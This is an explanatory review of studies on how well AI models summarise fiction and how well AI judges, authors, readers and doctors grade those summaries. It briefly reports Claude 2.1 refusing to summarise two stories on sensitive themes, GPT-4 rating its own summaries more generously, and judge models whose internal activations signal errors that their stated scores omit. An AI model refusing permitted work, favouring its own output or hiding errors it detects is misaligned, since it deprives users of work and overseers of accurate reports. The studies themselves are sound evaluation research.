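The stories had to be unpublished because a model may have been trained on material about a published one. A candidate trained on plot summaries and criticism of a famous novel can repeat them without having understood the novel, and a judge trained on the same material can recognise a correct summary without having understood it either. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that models wrote from memory with ones they wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books. The summaries written from the full text usually did better, but those from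 memory often won for some books, including *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. A language model graded the summaries, so the usual doubts about model judges apply to this result.

A candidate model's memory can also cause errors. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 summarised Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* but apparently drew on the television series. The judge, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, flagged time travel as absent from the book. A weak judge may be able to catch a strong model's mistake about a famous book because so many people have written about it. Catching such a mistake would be poor evidence that the judge could check a summary of a story absent from its training data.

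Subbiah and colleagues tested whether their stories were unfamiliar by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step. A text the model has memorised scores close to 1. The first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* scored 1.3, while the 25 stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6. The gap is wide, but the researchers could measure perplexity only on a small Llama 2 model, not on GPT-4 or Claude.

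Because the stories are unpublished, other researchers cannot simply run the same 25 through a newer model, although the researchers published their code, the writers' responses and the marked errors. The writers had to agree to let the researchers send their stories to OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The researchers asked the companies not to train on the stories and promised to delete their own copies when the study ended.

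### How the candidates summarised the stories

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B wrote the summaries. No story was longer than 9,900 tokens, or very roughly 7,500 words, so GPT-4 and Claude could process each one whole. The longer stories did not fit in Llama's context window, so the researchers split them at section or paragraph breaks, had Llama summarise each part, and then had it condense the partial summaries into one.

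Each model had to write a coherent, chronological summary of about 400 words that briefly introduced the characters and settings and included some analysis of the story. Claude averaged 373 words, while GPT-4 and Llama averaged about 500. Claude refused to summarise two stories, one about a shooting and the other involving sex and robbery, which left 73 summaries in total.

### Four ratings and twelve kinds of error

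Writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on four qualities. Those who did the optional task then highlighted the passages they considered wrong and labeled each one.

| Quality | What the writer rated | Errors the writer could mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the summary includes the important plot points | An insignificant detail, or something important described vaguely |
| Faithfulness | Whether it misrepresents or invents details | A mistake about a feeling, a character, a cause, an action or the setting |
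| Coherence | Whether it is fluent and easy to follow | Inconsistency, an abrupt transition, missing context or repetition |
| Analysis | Whether it correctly interprets some of the story's main themes | An interpretation that the story does not support |

A summary earned a 4 for analysis if it touched on themes, feelings or an interpretation that the story's writer had hoped to communicate. Strictly speaking, only the writer can judge whether a summary meets that standard. After rating all the summaries of a story, the writer ranked them by preference.

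The writers could mark errors only in what a summary contained. They could mention a serious omission in a comment, but it did not add to the error count. The counts therefore understate omissions, which are among the most damaging faults a summary can have.

### What the writers found

The table gives each candidate's average rating, with the share of its summaries that received a 4 in brackets.

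| Candidate | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.48 (56%) | 3.12 (44%) | 3.52 (60%) | 3.40 (56%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.17 (39%) | 2.65 (30%) | 3.41 (59%) | 3.26 (43%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.40 (12%) | 1.92 (8%) | 3.08 (32%) | 2.76 (20%) |

All three models did worst on faithfulness. Subbiah and colleagues report faithfulness mistakes in 56% of GPT-4's summaries, 70% of Claude's and 92% of Llama's. These figures count every rating below 4 as a mistake, even a 3, which meant the summary was mostly accurate but left some details unclear.

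Relying on the ratings alone could also miss errors. Summaries rated 4 for faithfulness averaged 0.89 marked faithfulness errors, about the same as the 0.87 in summaries rated 3. The writers rated the summaries before marking errors, so they may have noticed more on a closer reading, or they may have thought some errors too small to matter. In either case, whether a summary got a 3 or a 4 depended more on the writer's overall impression than on the number of errors.

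The researchers concluded that GPT-4 and Claude could produce excellent summaries, but only about half the time. For GPT-4, this reflects an average of 54% top ratings across the four qualities. At most 44% of GPT-4's summaries and 30% of Claude's could have been excellent in every respect, because no more than those shares received the top rating of 4 for faithfulness.

Llama's summaries were clearly the worst, with more than eight marked errors each, compared with about three for GPT-4. The writers preferred GPT-4's summaries to Claude's exactly as often as the reverse, and the difference between the two models' ratings was not statistically significant.

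### Errors that need an understanding of the story

In one story, the writer used the sentence "The cold settled into me" to imply that the narrator dies on a mountain summit. A summary correctly placed the narrator at the summit but described the death as a decision to stay there. A judge that compared the two texts sentence by sentence could easily miss this error, because it would have to infer the death from the sentence about the cold.

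Another story has an unreliable narrator. He describes himself as practical and logical, but his sentences are neither, and he claims to want a "small, normal life". When he meets a girl, he thinks she is just like him, and adds that she loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life. Nothing in the story suggests that she wants one, and it is doubtful that he does. GPT-4 took the narrator at his word and drew a reasonable conclusion from what he said.

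A third summary described a character as having a difficult relationship with their mother. In the story the two are close, and the difficulty is that the mother has almost died of cancer.

Mistakes about actions and feelings were the most common faithfulness errors, making up 62 of 104. The writers also marked 104 unsupported interpretations, 70 of them by Llama, and 64 passages that were too vague. Llama made 15 of the 18 mistakes about who a character was. The researchers attribute this to Llama reading longer stories in parts, which sometimes led it to merge two characters or split one in two.

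Omissions could be just as serious. When summarizing a story about a woman who desperately needs money, Claude left out the medical crisis that had put her in debt, so a reader of the summary would know what she did but not why.

All three models received lower ratings on the ten stories with unreliable narrators than on the other 15. Claude's average fell from 3.29 to 2.89 and GPT-4's from 3.45 to 3.28. With so few stories, most of them by four writers, these differences could be due to how strictly each writer rated as much as to the type of narrator. GPT-4 and Claude did no worse on stories with flashbacks than on stories told in order, and their ratings were no lower for longer stories.

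### GPT-4 and Claude as judges

The researchers then had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rate the same summaries. They could not use Llama because the longer stories did not fit in its context window. The prompt told the model that it was a skilled writer and editor, gave it the full story and the summary, and asked it the writers' four questions one at a time, in the same words. It asked the model to choose an answer but did not ask it to list errors or give reasons first.

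The table shows how closely each judge's ratings tracked the writers'. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The last column is a crude comparison, a count of the two-word sequences the summary shares with the story.

| Quality | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
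| Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Coherence | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Analysis | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

None of Claude's correlations with the writers' judgments was statistically significant. Counting shared word pairs, which requires no understanding of the text, correlated more strongly with those judgments than Claude did on everything except analysis, and it matched GPT-4 on coherence.

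Claude was also very lenient. It gave 85% of the summaries a 4 for faithfulness, while the writers gave a 4 to only 27%. If a 4 counts as a pass, Claude rejected 15% of the summaries, so it can have caught at most about 21% of those the writers found fault with. Most of the judges of feedback on student programs were similarly lenient. Claude also gave almost nothing but 3s and 4s, which limited how closely its ratings could track the writers'.

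GPT-4 underrated the coverage of all three candidates, perhaps because it could not identify the important details. Many writers complained that GPT-4's own summaries contained too much detail. On faithfulness, GPT-4 overrated only its own summaries, giving 64% of them a score of 4, while the writers gave that score to 44%.

Even GPT-4's best correlation would save few human ratings. By the formula that Dorner and colleagues used for expert labels, a correlation of 0.46 makes 100 of the writers' coverage ratings as useful as about 127, and a correlation of 0.37 makes 100 faithfulness ratings as useful as about 116. A developer with a single candidate could save even fewer, because the correlations combine all three candidates. Part of a grader's correlation could come from rating Llama's summaries lower overall, without finding any errors in them. This may largely explain the correlation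 for the count of shared word pairs, since GPT-4's summaries shared the most pairs with the stories and Llama's the fewest.

Breaking the task into smaller questions did not solve the problem. FABLES, an automated method that has a language model check a summary claim by claim, gave all three candidates an average score of about 0.99 out of 1. Yet the writers had marked an average of about 2.7 faithfulness errors per Llama summary. If each error affects one claim, a 500-word summary would have to contain about 270 claims for a score of 0.99 to be correct.

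### Weaker judges, or equally blind ones

This experiment did not test weak judges grading strong candidates. The two judges, GPT-4 and Claude, were also two of the three candidates. Both were stronger than the third, Llama, and the writers had no clear preference between GPT-4's summaries and Claude's. Claude might count as slightly weaker than GPT-4, but the correlations are not broken down by candidate, so they cannot show whether Claude had more trouble grading GPT-4's summaries.

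The models judging the summaries missed about as much as the models that wrote them. To reject its summary of the story with the unreliable narrator, GPT-4 would have had to doubt a narrator it had believed when writing the summary. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 rated its own summaries generously out of self-preference or because it read each story the same way twice.

The judges had the whole story, so most of their failures on faithfulness probably came from a capability gap. For the question about analysis, however, the researchers kept the wording they had used with the writers. The judge therefore had to say whether a summary touched on what "you hoped to communicate as the writer", although it had not written the story. A judge can try to infer the writer's intention from the story, but it faces an information gap wherever the story leaves that intention open.

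The prompt may have worsened the results. The researchers used it to get a general impression of each quality, and in the later study of explanations for denied requests, more specific questions made two of three judges much more accurate. The poor results therefore apply to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 as the researchers used them, and the same models might have graded more accurately with a better procedure.

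### What a source author adds

Writers know which implications in their stories are deliberate. When the summit story leaves the death unstated, its writer can say what happened, while any other grader has to argue from the text. This knowledge also helps writers notice omissions. A reader can check every sentence in a summary and still overlook a missing subplot, but the writer who included it for a reason is likely to notice its absence at once.

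Writers also review summaries of their own stories faster than other readers do. The researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read one story and review its summaries, while the writers needed about 5 to 10 minutes because they already knew the story. The time saved grows with the length of the text. Someone checking a summary of a published novel has to read the novel first, but the novelist could start with the summary.

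These advantages depend on the author remembering the work and caring about the result. The method is also hard to scale, because few writers have several good, finished, unpublished stories, and some of those who do will refuse to send them to AI companies. The nine who agreed may have been more curious about language models than most writers.

### What a source author may distort

Authors can misjudge a summary when they know things about the story that they left out of the text. A writer who intended a character to die may not notice that the text allows for the character's survival. A fair summary of the text would then lose marks for missing something only the writer knows. Literary critics have argued since the 1940s about whether an author's intention settles what a work means. For grading, the answer depends on the purpose of the summary. Authors are best placed to judge whether a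 summary conveys what they meant, but other readers provide better evidence of what the story conveys on its own.

Writers may also be attached to one interpretation of their story and mark down others that the text supports. Their comments suggest that this did not always happen. One writer, delighted by a summary, wrote that "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". Another used a summary to find weaknesses in their own story, noticing that "some minor characters are more flat than I want".

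But writers who are delighted by a summary can mark it generously. The summaries they gave a 4 for analysis contained an average of 1.22 interpretations that the same writers marked as unsupported. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the writers may have been impressed that a model could analyse their stories at all.

The most serious weakness is that only the writer graded the summaries of each story, so the study did not measure how often another careful reader would have agreed. The researchers did have three specialists in language processing sort 60 of the faithfulness errors into categories, and their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.51). But the writers had already identified these passages as errors, so this tested only whether people could agree on the type of error.

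The missing agreement rate makes the judges' low correlations harder to interpret. Some writers may have been stricter than others, and a writer might have given a different rating on another day. These inconsistencies would lower the correlation even for an excellent judge. They matter less for comparing the candidates, because each writer graded summaries from all three, apart from Claude's two refusals.

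Other expert studies avoid this weakness by not letting people judge their own material. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors each summarized the research on one clinical question, and three language models answered the same questions. Each doctor then graded all four summaries for five of the other questions, without knowing which summary a colleague had written. Each summary had five graders.

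The conflict of interest would have been more direct for the doctors, who would have been comparing their own writing with a model's, than for the writers in the Columbia experiment, who were not competing with the candidates. But the same idea would work for stories if one or two independent readers graded each summary alongside the author. Their disagreements would show where the author's verdict rested on something other readers could not find. Each extra reader would need 60 to 90 minutes per story, much more than the author does.

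News organisations have run larger studies, grading AI answers based on their own reporting. In a BBC study of February 2025, AI assistants introduced factual errors into almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content, according to the German broadcaster DW. In a follow-up with 22 public broadcasters, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers and found that 45% misrepresented the news, according to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (October 2025). Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because people who get their news from an AI assistant may stop going to broadcasters for it. But outsiders can check a disputed answer against the published article, which they could not do with an unpublished story.

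### The Washington Post's test of five chatbots

Criminal Law Library Blog's *Which AI Really Gets It?* describes a test of how well chatbots understand what they read, which the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler published in June 2025. Fowler asked 115 questions about a novel, medical research, legal agreements and speeches by Donald Trump. Some questions called for analysis, such as suggesting improvements to a contract. According to his introduction, reproduced in OODA Loop's *5 AI bots took our tough reading test. One was smartest*, the expert panel that judged the answers included the "original authors" of the book and scientific reports. The novelist and the medical researchers therefore helped judge answers about their own work.

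Erickson's *Which AI Bot Reads Best?* reports a test of ChatGPT running GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta AI running Llama 4, and Microsoft's Copilot. None scored above 70% overall. Claude came first, did best on law and medicine, and was the only chatbot to receive a perfect 10 for summarising a scientific paper. ChatGPT did best on the political speeches and on the novel, which is set in the American Civil War, but it was behind on law. One expert compared Gemini's account of the novel to the contribution of a clueless member of a book club. Claude was the only chatbot that never invented information, but it was not the best on literature.

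The overall scores need some caution because if a novelist is stricter than a lawyer, chatbots will appear worse at literature than at law even if they are equally good at both. Comparing chatbots within one subject is safer, but it depends on one novel and the views of very few people. The novel had also been published, so a chatbot could have drawn on reviews or other descriptions of it.

Fowler's test had no AI judges, so it doesn't show whether a model could have replaced the panel. It does show that a source author can grade both whole summaries and answers to specific questions. Specific questions make it easier to check whether a chatbot can identify a point that it might leave out of a summary for lack of space.

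### What the older scores leave open

*Reading Subtext* won a best-paper award from its journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, in 2025. In March 2026, an article from Columbia's engineering school, *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), still described the paper's three candidate models as state-of-the-art. The article quotes Subbiah as calling even the best model "essentially a coin flip" for reliably analysing any given story.

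That description fits GPT-4 as it was in late 2023, but not current models, which are far more capable. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which writers graded how current models summarized their books. Fowler's panel came closest, but the chatbots it tested are now out of date too.

*Attention Flows* (2026) tested newer models on fiction in a different way. It collected 5,400 summaries of 150 novels from nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared them with the novels' Wikipedia summaries. The models' wording overlapped very little with Wikipedia's, but this does not show that their summaries were bad, because two good summaries can differ in almost every sentence. Wikipedia editors also cannot confirm what a novelist intended.

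The two judges' scores are equally dated. Newer judges may well notice that a narrator is lying or has died, but newer candidates would also miss such things less often, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to see. To find out whether judges have improved as much as candidates, researchers would need new unpublished stories, their authors, and preferably a second reader for each story.

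## Readers checking summaries of whole novels

Few novelists are willing to grade summaries of unpublished work, but a recent novel may have thousands of readers. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read a new book for pleasure to check AI summaries of it. These readers knew what happened in the story, though not what its author privately intended. They judged one claim at a time and quoted evidence where they could, so others could check disputed verdicts. The writers who rated summaries of their own stories mostly gave overall impressions, which are much harder to check.

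### Checking a summary claim by claim

The researchers recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and bought 26 books that these recruits had read. All but two of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the candidate models were unlikely to have learned the plots in training. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or very roughly 90,000 words.

In February 2024, five models summarised the books. Each model summarised a book in sections and then merged neighbouring summaries until only one was left. GPT-4 split the result into single claims that made sense on their own. For example, in one summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals*, "she" had not heard from "him" in months and had decided to become a war correspondent. GPT-4 replaced the pronouns in the extracted claim with the names of Iris Winnow and her brother, Forest. The researchers checked 100 claims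 against the summaries and found nothing added or distorted. They separately checked 20 summaries and found that GPT-4 had skipped 3.8% of the sentences, mostly generic remarks about danger or intrigue.

The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They explained their verdicts and could quote from a searchable copy of the book. Readers earned $200 for checking all five summaries of a book, which took about 11 hours. In total, they judged 3,158 claims for $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim.

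People giving an overall verdict often pass a summary that is mostly right, even though, strictly, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Separate verdicts avoid this problem. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five small open models check every sentence of summaries that people had labelled only as a whole. On two of the four collections, the human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict rule, whichever model did the checking. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

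A person then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and confirmed that 61 contained errors. The review was small, and most of the collections had summaries of only a few sentences. Still, even weak judges can catch errors that people overlook if the judges check each sentence and the people give only one verdict on the whole summary.

### What the readers found

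The table shows the percentage of each candidate's claims that received each verdict. The readers could not verify the remainder.

| Candidate | Tokens read at a time | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
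| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 |

These scores are out of date because developers have replaced all five models. Claude had the advantage of reading most of the books whole, but that may not explain its lead, because GPT-4 Turbo read most of a typical book at once and did no better than GPT-4, which read a few pages at a time. Even Claude's summaries averaged about two claims each that the readers did not accept as fully faithful. Only a handful of the summaries from all five models were faithful throughout.

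Most claims had only one reader's verdict. For two of the books, a second reader gave the same verdict as the first on 91.3% of 115 claims (kappa = 0.62). Some of the disagreements are probably over claims on which careful readers can differ, so even an excellent judge would not match every label.

A list of claims also can't show what a summary has left out. The researchers therefore asked for general comments, and the readers complained of omissions in 52% of Claude's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They also complained that summaries dwelt on the ending or drew on pages outside the story. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals*, for example, ends with the author thanking her literary agent and copy editor, a claim that can be faithful to the file but doesn't belong in a summary of the novel.

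### A claim that no single passage can settle

One summary of R. F. Kuang's novel *Yellowface* contained the claim that Patricia Liu, the mother of the writer Athena, discovers that June has sold Athena's manuscript and confronts her. The reader rejected the claim because Patricia never confronts June.

No single sentence in the novel rules out this confrontation. To reject the claim, a judge has to be confident that it has found every scene involving the two women. A search for passages that resemble the claim will return scenes about Patricia, June and the manuscript, and these may make a confrontation seem likely.

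Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. The book directly contradicted 37% of them, while another 50% required the reader to infer the error from other things in the story. Even people who knew the answer sometimes had trouble proving it. One reader said the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

### Judges on the same claims

The researchers then gave the claims to AI judges. To limit the cost, they used seven of the shorter books and only the claims that readers had marked as clearly faithful (654) or clearly unfaithful (69). The judges labeled each claim with no evidence, with the readers' quotations, with five passages found by keyword search, or with the entire book. The table gives F1 scores for each kind of claim.

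| Evidence | Judge | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Entire book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Entire book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The high scores for faithful claims mean little, because so many of the claims were faithful that a judge accepting everything would have scored 0.95. On unfaithful claims, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.17 with no evidence, the same as a judge that rejected everything. With five retrieved passages, it scored only 0.25.

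The readers' own quotations helped no more than the retrieved passages. Many were short and full of pronouns, and the judge, unlike someone who had read the novel, did not know who "she" was. The entire book supplied that information, but the judges were not always capable of using it. About 75% of the unfaithful claims accepted by the two judges with the whole book required combining evidence from several places, compared with 63% of all unfaithful claims in the seven books.

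Neither judge caught any of the unfaithful claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries, even when given the whole book. There were very few of these claims, so this could be chance, but it fits the pattern in mathematics, where judges missed more of the errors made by stronger candidates.

The best judge also saved little money. Checking 723 claims with Claude 3 Opus cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim, because the judge had to process the whole novel again for every claim.

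### Newer tests on book-length text

A judge can also label a claim correctly for a bad reason. To make this less likely, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked readers of 67 novels, nearly all of them new, to write pairs of claims for *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Each pair had a true claim and a false version of it that differed in a detail. A judge gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero and one that guesses scores 25%.

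The project page for the collection, NoCha, gives an example from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character named Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. She fails because the object is actually the cure for a poison, not a key. A judge that relied on passages describing it as a key could easily expect her to succeed.

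The best judge, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right with the whole book, 49.7% with 50 retrieved passages, and 28.2% with five. Other people who had read some of the same novels labelled 97.4% of individual claims correctly. Individual claims are easier than pairs, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Readers also classified 121 of the pairs and found that 48% required reasoning over the entire book.

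By 2025, it was no longer clear that judges did better with the whole book than with retrieved passages. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) made new summaries of 22 of the FABLES books and extracted 734 claims. Nearly half repeated information that the original readers had accepted, and they labelled the rest themselves. The table gives each judge's true negative rate (the share of unsupported claims it rejected) and true positive rate (the share of supported claims it accepted).

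| Judge and method | True negative rate | True positive rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, entire book | 18% | 99% | $0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, entire book | 31% | 90% | $0.38 |
| GPT-4o, 15 retrieved passages | 70% | 83% | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o, VeriTrail, strict setting | 86% | 83% | $0.90 |
| GPT-4o, VeriTrail, lenient setting | 71% | 96% | $1.20 |

GPT-4o with 15 passages caught more than twice as many unsupported claims as either judge with the whole book. The judges were different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the evidence alone. The search was also better than the one in FABLES because it matched passages by meaning instead of by shared words, and the researchers reported the number of passages that had worked best. Still, the result shows that a judge given an entire novel may not use it.

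VeriTrail, the researchers' own method, traces a claim back through the partial summaries that a model used to build the final one. At each stage, the judge reads up to 40 sentences at a time and picks out any that bear on the claim. It decides whether those sentences support the claim, then moves back to the text behind them, until it reaches the novel. The strict setting rejects a claim after one unfavourable verdict, while the lenient setting requires three in a row or an unfavourable final check against the novel.

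In a smaller test on six books, most of the improvement on novels came from selecting sentences carefully. When the researchers replaced that selection with an automatic search for similar passages but kept the tracing, the method did worse than ordinary retrieval. The judge seems to do better with many small reading tasks than with one enormous one. With the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the strict setting cost $0.09 per claim. However, the tracing requires the partial summaries, which an outside grader usually doesn't have.

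*LongNovel* (2026) tested more recent judges on whole summaries of novels or of long stretches of novels. The source texts were in Chinese and English and ranged from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 summaries contained errors, either made by three older models or planted by models in human-written summaries. On texts of 100,000 tokens, balanced accuracy was 0.83 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 0.74 for GPT-5.2-chat and 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 100 summaries covered texts that long, so each figure could be off by 0.08 or 0.09.

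Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.76 on the shortest texts to 0.67 on the longest, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better on the longest texts. Some judges also wrongly flagged a paraphrase or the omission of a minor detail as an error. Sometimes a judge reported an error and then offered a correction identical to the original sentence.

Checking each short segment of a summary against matching parts of the novel helped only a judge that was already good. GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy rose by one or two points, while the older DeepSeek-v3's fell from 0.68 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. A summary passed only if every segment passed, so the judge's small mistakes accumulated. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of faithful segments and its errors are independent, it will reject 64% of faithful summaries that have 20 segments. Claim-by-claim verdicts are therefore more useful for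 locating errors, or for estimating the share of claims that are faithful, than for passing or failing a whole summary.

Training greatly improved small judges. Qwen3-8B scored 0.48 on the longest texts before training and 0.76 after training on several thousand similar examples, which was higher than untrained Claude Sonnet 4.5. A version trained only on model-written summaries with no planted errors still reached 0.71, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from learning to recognise the kinds of error the researchers had planted.

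Adding more judges was less useful. A majority vote of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than DeepSeek alone. Shared errors limit other juries, so this result is unsurprising.

### People and judges comparing summaries in 2026

A judge that misses individual errors may still recognise which of two sources tends to write better summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The source material included very long documents, science articles, groups of news stories, video and European legal texts.

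Three crowd workers ranked the six summaries of each item without knowing who had written them. They also rated how informative, faithful, coherent and concise each summary was. The same five models then ranked and rated the summaries in the same way. The researchers excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries to prevent self-preference.

Depending on the model, people preferred the human summary in 66 to 90% of comparisons, and the judges preferred it in 70 to 95%. Both groups rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful. Models did better on coherence, where people rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human writers. Earlier studies often asked only which summary people preferred, and Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may have missed gaps in content because the writing was smooth.

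Leaving out the self-judgments mattered. With them included, the order of human and model changed for some combinations of model and quality.

The people and the judges agreed on averages, so they could still disagree about many individual summaries. The people were also crowd workers, not experts chosen because they already knew the material. Their faithfulness ratings on the longest documents are probably less reliable than the judgments of readers who had finished the book. All five judges were leading models at the time, so the result doesn't show that a weak judge would have agreed with the people.

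### Errors a judge may detect but not report

When a judge model gives a faulty summary a high score, it may have failed to detect the fault, or its internal calculations may contain a sign of the fault that the score doesn't reflect. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for such signs in two open models with 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5.

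The judge models rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Three experts had already rated each summary, and the researchers treated the median of their ratings as correct. Just before each judge gave its rating, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate these activations into simpler signals. For each quality, they kept the few dozen signals that appeared unusually often in summaries the experts had rated high or low. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from those signals, using 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing.

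The table uses Krippendorff's alpha to show how well the judge's stated score and the probe agreed with the experts. Alpha is interpreted like kappa, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Quality | Gemma 3: stated score / probe | Qwen 3.5: stated score / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 / 0.56 | −0.11 / 0.60 |
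| Relevance | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, although the two differences for relevance could be due to chance. This suggests that judges detect some of the errors they appear to miss but don't report them. A clearer question or a better way of turning the judge's signals into a score might be enough to fix this, whereas a judge that never detected an error needs better evidence, more help or more ability.

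Part of the probe's advantage came from its training on expert ratings, which the judges had not seen. To allow for this, Haldar and colleagues trained a similar model to adjust the judges' stated scores. The adjustment improved the scores, but the probe remained better. The gap was largest in fluency, which may be partly because the judges penalised lower-case text that the experts ignored. All the summaries were in lower case, and the judges had instructions to look for formatting problems.

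The evidence is weakest for consistency with the source, the quality closest to faithfulness. On that measure, the probe beat Qwen 3.5's stated score but did worse than Gemma 3's. The study also shows only that the signals predict expert ratings, not that the judge identifies them as signs of an error or uses them in its score. To use a probe, a developer would need expert ratings to train it and access to the judge's activations, which companies do not usually provide for their closed models.

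The summaries covered short news articles and came from systems older than today's language models, so their errors were probably easier to detect than those in a current model's summary of a novel. The false claim about Patricia Liu might leave no sign for a probe to find, because the judge would first have to connect scenes from across the book.

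## Doctors and lawyers as graders

Checking medical or legal advice takes years of training, unlike checking a summary of a novel, which anyone who has read the book can do. Experts' time can go further if they write down what a good answer must contain and an AI judge then checks each point. OpenAI took this approach with HealthBench, a test of health advice that it released in May 2025.

### How HealthBench works

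OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The candidate model writes the next reply in each conversation, and the judge, GPT-4.1, grades it against a rubric that doctors wrote for that conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

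*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, so a reply can lose points for harmful advice. The judge decides only whether the reply meets each criterion. The final score is the points the reply earned divided by the most it could have earned.

### How the judge compared with doctors

To test the judge, 186 of the doctors decided whether replies met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 29,511 such cases, usually judged by two doctors each. The judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the doctors' verdicts. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44, since the doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time.

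The doctors were no better at predicting one another's verdicts. On the same cases, each doctor's macro-F1 against the others was 0.672, according to *MeditronFO* (2026). Gemma-4-31B, an open model small enough for many hospitals to run themselves, scored 0.698. The GPT-4.1 result also seems reliable, because *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. However, the doctors did better in a smaller comparison in *JHealthBench-L* (2026). On 52 of the conversations, its judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674, and the doctors scored 0.728 against each other.

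Matching the doctors is a modest achievement because they disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. If every case had two doctors, chance would produce about 65% agreement, and the doctors' kappa would be only about 0.36. No judge can agree with both doctors when they give opposite verdicts, so even the best possible judge would have a macro-F1 of about 0.86.

Little of this disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between doctors explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Excluding the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

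When a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, the odds of doctors disagreeing were about two and a half times as high. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but most of it would remain, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

### What the comparison leaves untested

The doctors checked the judge only on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria written for a single conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, which used HealthBench's questions and rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were of this kind. These criteria may be easier to grade, though the agreement figures do not test this. Deciding whether a reply names a certain drug takes less interpretation than deciding whether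 it expresses a suitable degree of uncertainty.

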